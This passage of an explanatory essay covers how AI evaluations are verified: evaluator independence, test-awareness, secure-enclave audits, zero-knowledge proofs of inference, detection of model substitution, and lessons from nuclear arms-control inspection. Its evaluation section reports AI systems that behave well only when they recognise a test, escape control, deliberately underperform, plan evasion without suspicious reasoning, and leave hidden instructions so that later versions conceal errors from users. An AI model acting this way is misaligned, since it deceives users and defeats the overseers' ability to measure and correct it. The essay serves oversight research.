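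Refusing payment reduces an evaluator's dependence on the company it evaluates but does not remove it. Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI except for computing and other practical support, but it still needs OpenAI's consent for the broader assessment planned for 2027. Goodfire's commercial ties to OpenAI could have been much closer. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, according to thezvi.

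Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argues that a truly independent investigation would not give the company the final say over much of what the assessors examine. But evaluators have published findings that companies probably would not have chosen to publicise. METR's spring report concluded that agents inside leading companies could plausibly escape human control on a small scale, and the pilot agreements gave the four companies no right to approve the report. METR's November report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models led to calls for new regulation, according to NPR. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that a separate October agreement allows METR to publish its assessments of Anthropic without prior approval.

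Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also propose a nonprofit body that would oversee auditors under government-approved standards and could withdraw their accreditation. An evaluator that lost one company's goodwill would then still have recognised status, although it would need clients or public funding to survive.

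Employees depend on the company even more than evaluators do. Thezvi writes that OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's work on the Hugging Face attack, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may have made other employees more careful about what they tell evaluators.

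### When models recognise a test

Full access and independence do not help evaluators much if a model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI says that models' awareness of being evaluated has influenced tests of their alignment (whether they pursue the goals their developers intended). It also found that o3 and later models reasoned more about the test situation as reinforcement learning progressed.

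Repeating a test does not correct this kind of error. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of tasks that it believes are real, but recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves perfectly in those. The test would show a misbehaviour rate of

0.10 × 0.10 = 1%.

An evaluator who ran the test 10,000 times would get a precise estimate of 1%, even though the rate in real use was ten times higher.

Embedded evaluators have an advantage because they can also study what models do outside tests. For example, UA.News reports that during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found that the model had begun leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors from users. Evaluators can find behaviour like this in records of training and internal use without having to design a test for it.

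Those records are often too large for people to read in full. The team that investigated the Hugging Face attack had to delegate much of its analysis to AI agents, and warned that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Reading a random sample avoids the delegation but can miss rare events. If models attempted subversion in one session in 1,000, a sample of 3,000 sessions would contain no attempt about

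(1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

of the time. A clean sample of that size would therefore be fairly good evidence that the true rate was lower. But at half that rate, the sample would miss every attempt about 22% of the time, and a company that ran a million sessions would still have about 500 attempts.

The calculation also assumes that readers would recognise an attempt if they saw one. Apollo's answer to its third question therefore depends on its answer to the fourth, which is whether the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. If a model can plan to evade its controls without writing anything suspicious in its chain of thought, evaluators could read every transcript and still wrongly conclude that it had made no attempt.

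## Proving a test result without revealing the model

An embedded evaluator sees a developer's secrets and agrees not to publish some of them. To check a narrow claim such as "model M scored below the limit on test T", the evaluator may not need to see those secrets. Computer scientists have developed two ways to check such a claim without revealing the model's weights. In one, a protected chip runs the test and signs the score. In the other, the developer runs the model and supplies a mathematical proof that it did so correctly.

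### Fixing the model and the test in advance

Both methods start with cryptographic commitments, which rely on hashes, the short codes that change if a file changes. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from a hash to the file, or to find two files with the same hash. A developer that publishes the hash of M's weights therefore commits to that exact file without revealing it.

The auditor commits to the questions, the grading program and the limit in the same way before the model is scored, so nobody can choose a limit afterwards that gives a pass. The contents of a short file can be guessed from its hash. If the auditor published only the hash of the number 50, anyone could hash every number from 0 to 100 and find the match. The auditor therefore adds a long random number to the limit before hashing, and reveals both after the test.

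### Running the test in a secure enclave

A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that runs a program out of its owner's sight. It encrypts the memory it uses, so even the company that owns the computer should be unable to read or alter the program's data. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to test AI models in enclaves when the developer and the auditor do not trust each other. With the commitments added, it works roughly as follows:

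1. The enclave starts from a published program and creates a pair of encryption keys. Anyone can lock a file with the public key, but only the enclave can unlock it.
2. The chip signs an attestation, a statement that identifies the program it is running and the public key.
3. The developer and the auditor check the signature and confirm that the program is one they have inspected. The developer then sends the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the encrypted test.
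4. The enclave unlocks both, hashes them and compares the results with the published codes. It stops if either differs.
5. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area that prevents the model or the test software from interfering with the rest of the program.
6. The chip signs a second attestation that links the score to both codes. The enclave sends it to a transparency log, a public register designed to expose any later change to its entries.

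The developer never sees the questions, and the auditor never sees the weights. Outsiders can check the signature and the codes themselves, but they still have to trust several people and companies:

| Part of the process | What outsiders still have to trust |
|---|---|
| The developer's commitment | That the file is the model the developer actually sells |
| The auditor's commitment | That the auditor chose a suitable test and kept the questions secret |
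| The enclave's program | That the people who inspected it found any errors or back doors |
| Attestation | That the chip maker designed the chip correctly and protected its signing keys |
| The test run | That nobody with physical access tampered with the machine |
| The transparency log | That its operator shows everyone the same entries |

### The Attestable Audits prototype

Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which run on ordinary processors instead of the graphics processors (GPUs) that normally run language models. They used Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, and quantised it (compressed each weight to 4 bits) so that it would fit into memory. They ran 500 prompts from each of three tests, which covered general knowledge, text similarity and toxic conversation. For comparison, they ran the model at higher precision on a GPU.

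| | Compressed model in the enclave | Higher-precision model on a GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on the knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Toxic outputs | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much per token as the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares the GPU with an ordinary processor without an enclave, and adding the enclave roughly doubles the processor's cost. A test of 100 questions with 500-token answers would take about seven and a half hours in the enclave and four minutes on the GPU.

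The difference between the two models' scores matters more for compliance than the cost does. If this had been a danger test with a limit of 55%, the compressed model would have passed with 51.4%, while the fuller version would have failed with 58.9%. Schnabl and colleagues include a preparatory step in which an enclave attests that it made the compressed model from the original. This confirms where the tested model came from, but the two versions can still fall on different sides of a limit. Either the developer must sell the version that the enclave tested, or the auditor must leave a margin for the difference.

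Grading poses a similar difficulty because the enclave releases only one overall score, to protect the test and the model. In the prototype, excluding answers that the grading software could not read would have raised the knowledge score from 51.4% to 57.4%. An auditor who saw only the lower figure would not know that about one answer in ten was unreadable. In a danger test, unreadable answers make the model look safer than it is, so the enclave should at least report how many there were.

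Newer GPUs have built-in enclave features, which Schnabl and colleagues expect to cut the overhead to as little as five times. These enclaves may still not accommodate the largest models. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary by the research group FAR.AI of a May meeting on AI verification, says that current enclaves are generally unsuitable for frontier models whose weights take up several terabytes. Developers have their own reasons to solve this problem. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents the technology as a way to protect the company's model weights and its users' data.

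Researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on commercial enclaves. Intel and AMD published advisories in response, according to SecurityWeek, but SC Media reports that neither intends to issue mitigations. A developer that hosts the test in its own data centre has physical access to the chips, so an auditor should prefer a neutral site or a sealed enclosure that records tampering. The test could also run separately on chips from two makers. An attacker would then have to break both to fake matching scores, but could still steal the weights or the questions by breaking either one.

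### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof avoids the need to trust a chip maker. The developer, called the prover, states: "I have weights that match this published code, and on these questions they give these answers." Anyone can act as the verifier and check the proof. A system of this kind needs three properties:

- **Completeness:** if the statement is true and the prover follows the procedure, the verifier accepts the proof.
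- **Soundness:** if the statement is false, the prover has almost no chance of getting a proof accepted.
- **Zero knowledge:** the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the statement.

Physicists have proposed using the same principle to check that a nuclear warhead is genuine without learning its design. For AI models, researchers mostly use succinct proofs. According to Lean's *ArkLib*, these are typically far smaller than the original computation and take much less computing to check than repeating it would.

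A zero-knowledge proof protects the weights better than it protects the test, because the developer has to run the model and so must see the questions. In an enclave, the developer never learns them. The auditor can stop the developer from training M to pass by revealing the questions only after the developer has committed to the weights. But the developer could still use the questions to train its next model, so the auditor would need new ones each time.

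### Turning a model's arithmetic into a proof

A language model mostly multiplies numbers and adds the results. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) explains how to turn this arithmetic into a statement that a computer can prove exactly.

The developer starts by converting the model to whole-number arithmetic, so that rounding no longer varies with the hardware. Suppose one step multiplies the inputs 2 and 4 by the weights 3 and 5:

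3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 26.

If the model then divides 26 by 8 and rounds down, the result is 3. To prove this, the prover shows that 26 = 8 × 3 + 2 and that the remainder, 2, is between 0 and 7. No other result satisfies both conditions. For more complicated functions, the prover shows that each pair of input and output appears in a fixed public table.

Proof systems do this arithmetic as if on a clock, starting again from zero when they reach a large prime number. On a clock with seven hours, 15 and 1 are the same, so a dishonest prover could claim that 3 × 5 equals 1. Solberg uses a clock with about 2.13 billion hours and proves that no sum in the model is large enough to go all the way round.

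A large model produces billions of such equations, and checking each one would take the verifier as long as running the model. The prover instead encodes them in polynomials (expressions such as x² + 3x + 2) that equal zero everywhere if every equation holds. If even one equation fails, the resulting polynomial is zero at only a few points. The verifier picks a point at random and checks the value there. In the simplest case, a polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, so if there are N points to choose from, an error escapes with a probability of at most

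d / N.

With a polynomial of degree 1,000 and the roughly 2¹²⁴ points that Sable uses, the chance that a false claim passes one check is about 2⁻¹¹⁴. A complete proof contains many such checks and some weaker ones, and Solberg estimates that a given attempt to cheat has about a 2⁻¹⁰³ chance of success, or one in 10³¹. The software derives each random point from a hash of what the prover has already committed to, so the prover cannot pick a convenient point, and anyone can check the finished proof later.

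### How large a model can developers prove?

Two years ago, these methods were far too slow for frontier models. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that zkLLM, a 2024 system, needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, after 986 seconds of preparation. A 2025 compiler took about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) focused on the much smaller GPT-2, which Solberg says it could prove in about 22 seconds.

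Two systems reported in November 2026 are much faster. Anthropic released one, FlashProve, a prototype it built with collaborators at the universities EPFL and MIT and the company StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Solberg, who works for MoonMath.ai, published the other, Sable.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
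|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters, all active |
| Proving speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens per second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, or about 44 per second |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Proof size | About 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
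| Time to check a proof | About 17 seconds | About 19 seconds |
| Computing compared with normal use | 70 to 95 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

An earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same Llama model, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. At 110 tokens per second, FlashProve would need about nine seconds. The start-up Attestable says it can prove 53 to 77 tokens per second with a different model, but it has not published its code, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). Attestable labels its results as alpha, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*.

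These speeds are high enough for some real tests. For a test of 100 multiple-choice questions, each filling FlashProve's 1,024-token limit, one GPU could produce the proofs in about 16 minutes. The proofs would take up 1.9 GB, and an auditor could check them in under half an hour on an ordinary processor. But 1,024 tokens is too short for a test in which an AI agent spends hours trying to break into a computer network, and an auditor learns more about serious danger from such tests than from multiple-choice questions.

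Sable handles longer texts, but every proof leaks a little information about the weights. Solberg estimates that an observer could recover a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs. With one proof per question, 200 runs of a 100-question test would reach that number. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are public, or auditors whom the developer trusts with the weights. FlashProve hides the weights, but the provider must repeat a 39-minute preparation step after about 16 million requests. According to Infobae, FlashProve does not hide the model's architecture, and the time it takes to generate a proof could leak information about the weights.

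Both systems prove how the whole-number version of a model behaves, which differs slightly from how the usual version behaves. On a standard text, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. For FlashProve, Solberg cites disagreement rates of 6.8% and 9.4% on two sets of text. If each token had an independent 6.8% chance of differing, only about one 100-token answer in 1,100 would match throughout. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary answers matched FlashProve's version at every token.

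Test scores are more stable than exact wording. Sable's versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on a general-knowledge test and within 1.7 points on a mathematics test. An auditor could allow for a gap of that size unless the model scored very close to the limit. However, the gap could be larger on a danger test.

The proof is also only as reliable as the software that checks it. Anthropic's team used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove the security of FlashProve's protocol and to build a slow reference verifier. The faster verifier has given the same result as the reference verifier on every test proof, but the Lean proof does not cover it. According to Help Net Security, the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all describe the same system. An error in the prover could not make a correct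 verifier accept a false proof, but it could expose the model's weights.

Methods that need less computation provide less certainty. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a protocol in which the developer commits to all the intermediate results of a run and then reveals a small sample of them. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove a run of a 7-billion-parameter model. The sample could miss cheating confined to a small part of the run, so this approach suits routine checks better than a single decisive one. Proofs of training are less advanced. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) tested one on models of up to 13 billion parameters.

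### Checking that customers get the tested model

A proven score for M doesn't help customers if the developer serves them a different model. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the nine companies they studied gave outsiders a way to check whether the model being served was the one tested. Qu and colleagues point out that providers can save money by substituting a smaller model.

A provider that cooperates can attach evidence to each answer. In the final stage of Attestable Audits, an enclave runs the model for customers and signs a statement that links the model's code, its audit score, the prompt and the answer. FlashProve does this with proofs instead. Proving every answer would multiply the provider's computing, but an auditor could ask for proofs of a random sample. At 90 times the normal computing per proof, proving one answer in 1,000 would add about 9% to the total. If the provider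 had used a substitute model for 1% of its answers, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of those answers about 95% of the time. The auditor must choose the sample after the provider has answered, or the provider could use the real model only when it expected a check. The provider would also have to serve the whole-number version of the model to everyone. Otherwise honest answers would fail the check, unless the auditor accepted a looser match, which would also make cheating easier.

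Without the provider's cooperation, checkers have to rely on statistics. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared a set of answers from a known model with a set from the service under suspicion. They measured how similar two answers were by counting the positions at which both had the same token. If S is the average similarity between pairs of answers, the distance between the known model P and the service Q is

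S(P, P) + S(Q, Q) − 2 × S(P, Q).

Suppose two answers from P match at 30% of positions on average, and so do two answers from Q. If a pair with one answer from each also matches at 30%, the distance is zero. If it matches at only 22%, the distance is 0.16. To judge whether chance could explain this distance, the checker can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and see how often a distance at least as large appears.

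Gao and colleagues set the test to wrongly flag an honest service 5% of the time. With an average of 10 answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts, it typically detected 77.4% of modified models, including compressed and retrained ones. They then tried it on 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, for less than $1 each, and flagged 11. They would have expected only one or two flags if all 31 had been honest, so most of the 11 probably differed from Meta's release.

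An evaluator could use the same test for a closed model by saving a few hundred answers during the evaluation and later comparing them with answers from the public service. A pass would be weaker evidence than a failure. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the test to companies reselling access to models such as GPT-5, warns that a pass does not certify that a service is faithful, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

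Evaluators who have the weights can run a much more precise check. Software picks each token from the model's probabilities using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Karvonen and colleagues had the provider and the evaluator use the same seed, so both should pick nearly the same tokens. More than 98% matched, and most of the remaining differences came from rounding on different hardware. Their method distinguished a model compressed to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly after 300 tokens. It was less reliable at detecting small changes to the randomness setting when the evaluator and the provider used different GPUs. A second version compares compressed records of the model's internal calculations and needs only two tokens to detect the same compression. However, it confirms only that the model could have processed the text, not that the model wrote it.

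*FlashProve-Next* (2026), an independent project despite its name, aims to spot-check closed models without changing how providers normally serve them. In a small test on a model with 600 million parameters, more detailed checks were much better at detecting that the provider had secretly compressed the weights to 8 bits. Checking records taken between the model's layers revealed the compression in only 3.3% of the sampled work. Checking individual matrix multiplications raised this to 68%, and the strictest version reached 100%. The test simulated the compression and used six prompts, so it provides little evidence of how well the checks would work on a frontier model.

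Customers and watchdogs usually have only black-box access to a model, and false accusations can be a serious problem for them. *CertClaim* (2026) compared methods for checking which model powers a coding service. Some older methods that detected most substitutes also wrongly flagged between 50.9% and 83.3% of honest services. More conservative methods detected between 53.8% and 87.5% of substitutes. CertClaim's own method detected every substitute in all settings but one, where it detected 80%. It wrongly flagged at most 7.1% of honest services.

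Even that error rate could produce many false accusations if most services are honest. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 services use a substitute. A method that flags all 50, along with 7.1% of the 950 honest services, would wrongly flag about 67, so most of the flagged services would be honest. At an error rate of 50.9%, it would wrongly flag about 484. A regulator should therefore treat a failed black-box test as grounds for demanding records or a proof, but not for imposing a fine.

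A dishonest provider can also try to avoid detection. In one CertClaim setting, the detection rate fell to 91.7% when the provider sent only about a quarter of requests to a substitute model. If a provider can recognise the test prompts, it can answer those with the real model.

The weights alone do not determine what customers get. According to Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity*, Anthropic at first changed how Fable handled requests about developing frontier language models without making this visible to users. After public criticism, it began visibly passing such requests to another model, Opus 4.8. The commitment should therefore cover the instructions, filters and routing as well as the weights.

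### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof can still certify a misleading score, because T may measure the wrong danger or M may recognise the test and deliberately do badly. An embedded evaluator could investigate further, but an auditor cannot if the enclave runs a fixed test and releases only one number.

Enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs both make it harder to hide unfavourable runs. In an enclave, the developer cannot rehearse a secret test alone, because the auditor has to supply the encrypted questions for each run. The enclave also publishes an attestation when it starts, so the transparency log could record runs that never produced a score. Among the zero-knowledge methods, FlashProve makes the model choose tokens without randomness, so repeating a test gives the same answers. Sable allows randomness but takes the seed partly from the client, which stops the developer from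 trying seeds until it gets a favourable score.

A developer could still prepare five slightly different models, commit to all of them, test each and publish only the lowest score. An auditor could prevent this by requiring the developer to name the release version before the test and to log every result. But the log would not include tests the developer ran privately on ordinary computers, which might already have shown that the model was dangerous. An auditor would need internal records or a whistleblower to find those results.

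Undeclared models are harder still to detect, because a proof covers only the file the developer committed to. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic's suggestion that proofs "could contribute to a toolkit for verifying compliance with AI pacing requirements". Constantin reports that regulators could use them to check that a provider's chips were serving approved models. This check would work for each answer that came with a proof. But a developer could comply on those chips while training a more dangerous model in another building. To rule that out, an inspector would have to account for the developer's other chips, which is why proposals for agreements between states rely on monitoring hardware.

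## The 1963 nuclear test-ban talks and the security cost of inspection

A company that lets a regulator inspect its chips risks exposing its trade secrets, and a state that lets in a rival's inspectors also risks showing them where its missiles are. In the early 1960s, this fear helped prevent the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain from banning all nuclear tests, although the leaders of all three apparently wanted to.

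### Three inspections or seven

When the three governments began negotiating in Geneva in October 1958, their experts had already agreed that outsiders could readily detect tests in the air and the oceans. Underground tests were harder to detect because only seismic waves reached distant observers, and a small explosion could look like an earthquake. Western governments therefore wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors in the Soviet Union.

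The United States at first asked for about 20 inspections a year. According to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*, the Soviet Union offered three in August 1960 and withdrew the offer in November 1961. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered two or three again in December 1962, believing that the US negotiator Arthur Dean had suggested two to four. Kennedy (1963) replied in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* that the only figure Dean had mentioned was eight to ten. Dean had spoken to the Soviet deputy foreign minister without an interpreter, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

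By February 1963, Moscow was offering three inspections and Washington was asking for seven. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, privately suggested settling at about five, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on his letter to Kennedy. In April, Kennedy and Macmillan told Khrushchev that the two sides also had to agree on how inspectors would work (State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963)). Khrushchev wanted to fix the number before discussing such details, while the Western governments wanted to settle most of the details first. An article in War on the Rocks notes that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and that neither came from a seismologist.

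Instruments could not pinpoint a tremor, so the 1958 experts expected each inspection team to search 40 to 80 square miles of Soviet territory, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*. Llewellyn Thompson, the US ambassador in Moscow, thought Khrushchev was obsessed with the idea that the West wanted to locate his missiles and probably cared even more about hiding how weak he was, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on their talks in July 1962.

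Kennedy offered to accept any reasonable precautions against spying while inspectors travelled to a site. But on 15 July 1963, Khrushchev told Kennedy's envoy, Averell Harriman, that he would no longer accept even one inspection. He compared the West to a cat that promised to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room, but Khrushchev replied that the cat would eat the bacon as soon as that person looked away (State Department's *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*). He would still allow "black boxes", which were sealed, automatic seismic stations.

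The negotiators then excluded underground tests. On 5 August, ministers signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. It has no provisions for verification, because the parties assumed each could monitor the others from outside. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, or about one a week.

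### Why seismology left doubt

*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) explains that the experts who met in 1958 had data from only one underground nuclear test. They accepted only one way to identify an explosion, which was to check the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so the ground should first move up at every station, whereas in an earthquake it should first move down at some of them. Background noise could hide this movement when the signal was weak. A host country could also fake it by switching a few wires, so the Western experts would not rely on stations run by the Soviet Union.

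The experts first estimated that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year would look like five-kiloton explosions. After further American tests, the US Air Force seismologist Carl Romney raised the estimate to between 700 and 3,000, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China. By the early 1970s, it was apparent that the true figure for those two countries was about zero.

Romney had overestimated the number of earthquakes and underestimated what a good network could detect. He had also misjudged the size of the bomb behind a given signal. He apparently used the formula

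m = 3.9 + ⅔ log₁₀ Y,

where m is the magnitude of the tremor and Y is the bomb's yield in kilotons. On this formula, a tremor of magnitude 4.75 meant a bomb of about 19 kilotons. For the main Soviet test site, researchers later found

m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y,

which gives only 2.5 kilotons for the same tremor. Monitors could therefore have detected much smaller Soviet tests than American officials believed.

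Other findings gave good reason for caution. When the United States exploded a three-kiloton device in New Mexico in December 1961, seismologists estimated its depth at about 130 kilometres instead of the true 350 metres. They would have classified it as an earthquake under the rules the Soviet Union had proposed. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, had calculated that a state could reduce a test's seismic signal by a factor of up to 300 by exploding the device in a huge underground cavity. A government panel thought a factor of ten more likely. Such cavities were also hard to build. An American project to dig one for an experiment had spent more than $3.2 million by 1965 without starting construction.

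Richards and Zavales conclude that by the end of the decade, monitoring had reached the standard Washington wanted in 1963. They also doubt that the US Senate would have approved a complete ban even if the two sides had agreed on how many inspections to allow, so better seismology might not have saved it.

### How much detection is enough

A simple model shows why a difference of four inspections could matter. Suppose that cheating gains a state G if nobody detects it and costs it L if somebody does, both compared with obeying the treaty. If the chance of detection is p, the expected value of cheating is

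(1 − p)G − pL.

Cheating stops being worthwhile when this falls to zero, so deterrence requires

p ≥ G / (G + L).

With G = 4 and L = 6, p must be at least 0.4.

By 1962, American officials expected 10 to 15 unidentified tremors of magnitude 4.75 or more in the Soviet Union each year. If one of 12 such tremors were a secret test, and inspectors chose sites at random and always recognised a test when they visited one, three inspections would have a 3/12, or 0.25, probability of catching it, which is too low to deter. Macmillan's figure of five would raise the probability to 0.42, just above the minimum needed to deter, and seven would raise it to 0.58.

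The values of G and L are invented, and small changes to the example can favour the Soviet offer. If two of the 12 tremors were secret tests, three inspections would catch at least one of them about 45% of the time. If better seismology cut the list to six tremors, three inspections would catch a single test half the time. Inspections would still miss any test too faint to make the list.

L also depends on what happens after detection. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US think tank, argues that Washington is typically reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. If the other side acted on only half the violations it detected, and the cheat kept its gain from the rest, p would have to reach 0.8.

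### The trade-off between transparency and security

Arms races are expensive, so rivals should often gain by agreeing to limit them, but they rarely do. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) call this explanation incomplete, because a state can always remove its rival's doubt by giving inspectors enough access.

Coe and Vaynman argue that access shows inspectors more than whether a state is complying. Inspectors who check a military base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. An agreement therefore has to meet two requirements, which Coe and Vaynman call transparency and security. Cheating must be likely enough to come to light, and the inspecting state must not learn so much that it would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement.

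They model this formally with two states, one that may secretly arm and one that may monitor it. If inspection carries no security cost, an agreement is always possible in the model, however tempting it is to cheat. The simple formula above gives the same result, because G / (G + L) is always below 1 and inspectors with enough access can raise p as high as necessary.

The simplest way to add a security cost to the example is to have the inspected state bear it, although in Coe and Vaynman's model the limit comes from the inspecting state's temptation to exploit what it learns. Suppose that the agreement is worth 3 to the inspected state before subtracting the loss from revealed secrets, and that this loss grows in proportion to p. The state suffers the loss whether or not it cheats, so deterrence still requires p to be at least 0.4.

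| | Ordinary inspection | Less revealing inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Security cost | 10p | 5p |
| Highest p the state will accept | 3/10 = 0.3 | 3/5 = 0.6 |
| Lowest p that deters cheating | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Result | No agreement possible | Agreement possible with p between 0.4 and 0.6 |

Ordinary inspection thorough enough to deter cheating harms the inspected state's security more than the agreement benefits it. The less revealing method halves that harm and makes a deal possible. The deal would collapse if the other side acted on only half of the violations it detected, because deterrence would then require a detection chance of 0.8 and the state will accept at most 0.6. Rivals can also do without inspection if satellites and spies already provide a detection chance of 0.4.

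### The historical evidence

The outcome in 1963 fits this account. The parties banned the tests they could monitor from outside and left out the ones that needed inspection.

Coe and Vaynman find a similar pattern between the two world wars. The great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in shipyards where spies could count them. They failed to limit armies and air forces, partly because factories that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers. Inspectors had managed to check such limits in Germany after its defeat, but Britain would not accept inspectors at home. Its navy minister feared that inspections would expose the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it.

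American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on an arms freeze in 1964 but succeeded in the similar SALT I talks, after satellites had improved enough to check compliance. Satellites could not reliably track the mobile missiles covered by the later Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. For that treaty, the United States first proposed inspections of any missile site at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms.

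In the second round of INF talks, from 1985, American officials proposed access to a single production plant. A sensor there would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles. The officials knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but judged the chance of detection high enough. Soviet leaders dropped their objections after deciding that their generals mainly wanted to hide waste and incompetence. This is the closest real case to the right-hand column of the table.

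Iraq in the 1990s shows how a government's fear for its security can make it look guilty. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors, especially at his palaces and at the security office that had hidden those programmes and also protected his life. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. Senior US officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had weapons to hide, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

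The evidence on Iraq is strong because it includes captured recordings of Saddam and his officials discussing the risk. Records of internal Soviet debates are harder to obtain. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the three settings they studied account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. They chose those settings for their variety rather than sampling failed negotiations at random. Their cases therefore establish that the trade-off can prevent agreement, but are weaker evidence of how often it does.

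### Other explanations

In *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), Maurer argues that governments have used arms control to seek advantage as well as stability and disarmament. A state that expects to win an arms race might refuse a treaty even if inspection posed no security risk. Coe and Vaynman reply that such a state should still prefer to secure its lead by treaty, without paying for the race. Such a treaty is possible only if the rival agrees about who would win and accepts the weaker position.

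Earlier scholars saw domestic politics as the main obstacle. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks at home can block a treaty only because the trade-off keeps inspection too weak to satisfy them. Kennedy's difficulties in the Senate fit either view. Vaynman has since given politics a larger role. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), she argues that uncertainty from events such as a change of leader can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*.

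Khrushchev may also have had a reason to want a quick treaty without inspection. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the Moscow talks records that Harriman suspected him of planning to use the ban to isolate China, his rival for leadership of the communist world. Fear of spying explains Khrushchev's dislike of inspections, but it does less to explain why he offered three in some years and none in others.

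### Nuclear, chemical and biological inspection

The security cost of inspection depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) examines how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and how far it is integrated into ordinary industry. When the uses look alike, inspectors need closer access to find a violation. That access exposes more secrets unrelated to weapons if the technology is widespread in industry.

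Nuclear material is relatively easy to verify. Reactors and enrichment plants are large and few, and inspectors can measure what they produce. If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of material, receives 20 and ships out 30, it should have 90 left. If inspectors find only 85, the operator has to account for the other five. According to *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026), the International Atomic Energy Agency also compares a state's declarations with data from the agency's inspections and with outside information such as news reports and scientific papers. The agency keeps the declarations confidential.

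Turning nuclear material into a weapon is harder to monitor, because a state can do it quickly at an ordinary military base. The 2015 agreement with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Coe and Vaynman suggest that Iran would have considered it too dangerous to allow access to those bases, because this could have helped the United States choose targets.

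Chemical weapons are harder to separate from civilian industry because ordinary factories make or use some of the same ingredients. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member state. The host may use managed access, an inspection under agreed limits that protect unrelated secrets. The host can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict the analysis of samples to a search for relevant chemicals. It can let inspectors pick a limited number of buildings at random. If the host withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to prove its compliance in another way.

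Like the INF sensor, these rules are meant to reduce the security cost of inspection more than they reduce the chance of detection. But no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so there is little evidence of how managed access would work in a serious dispute.

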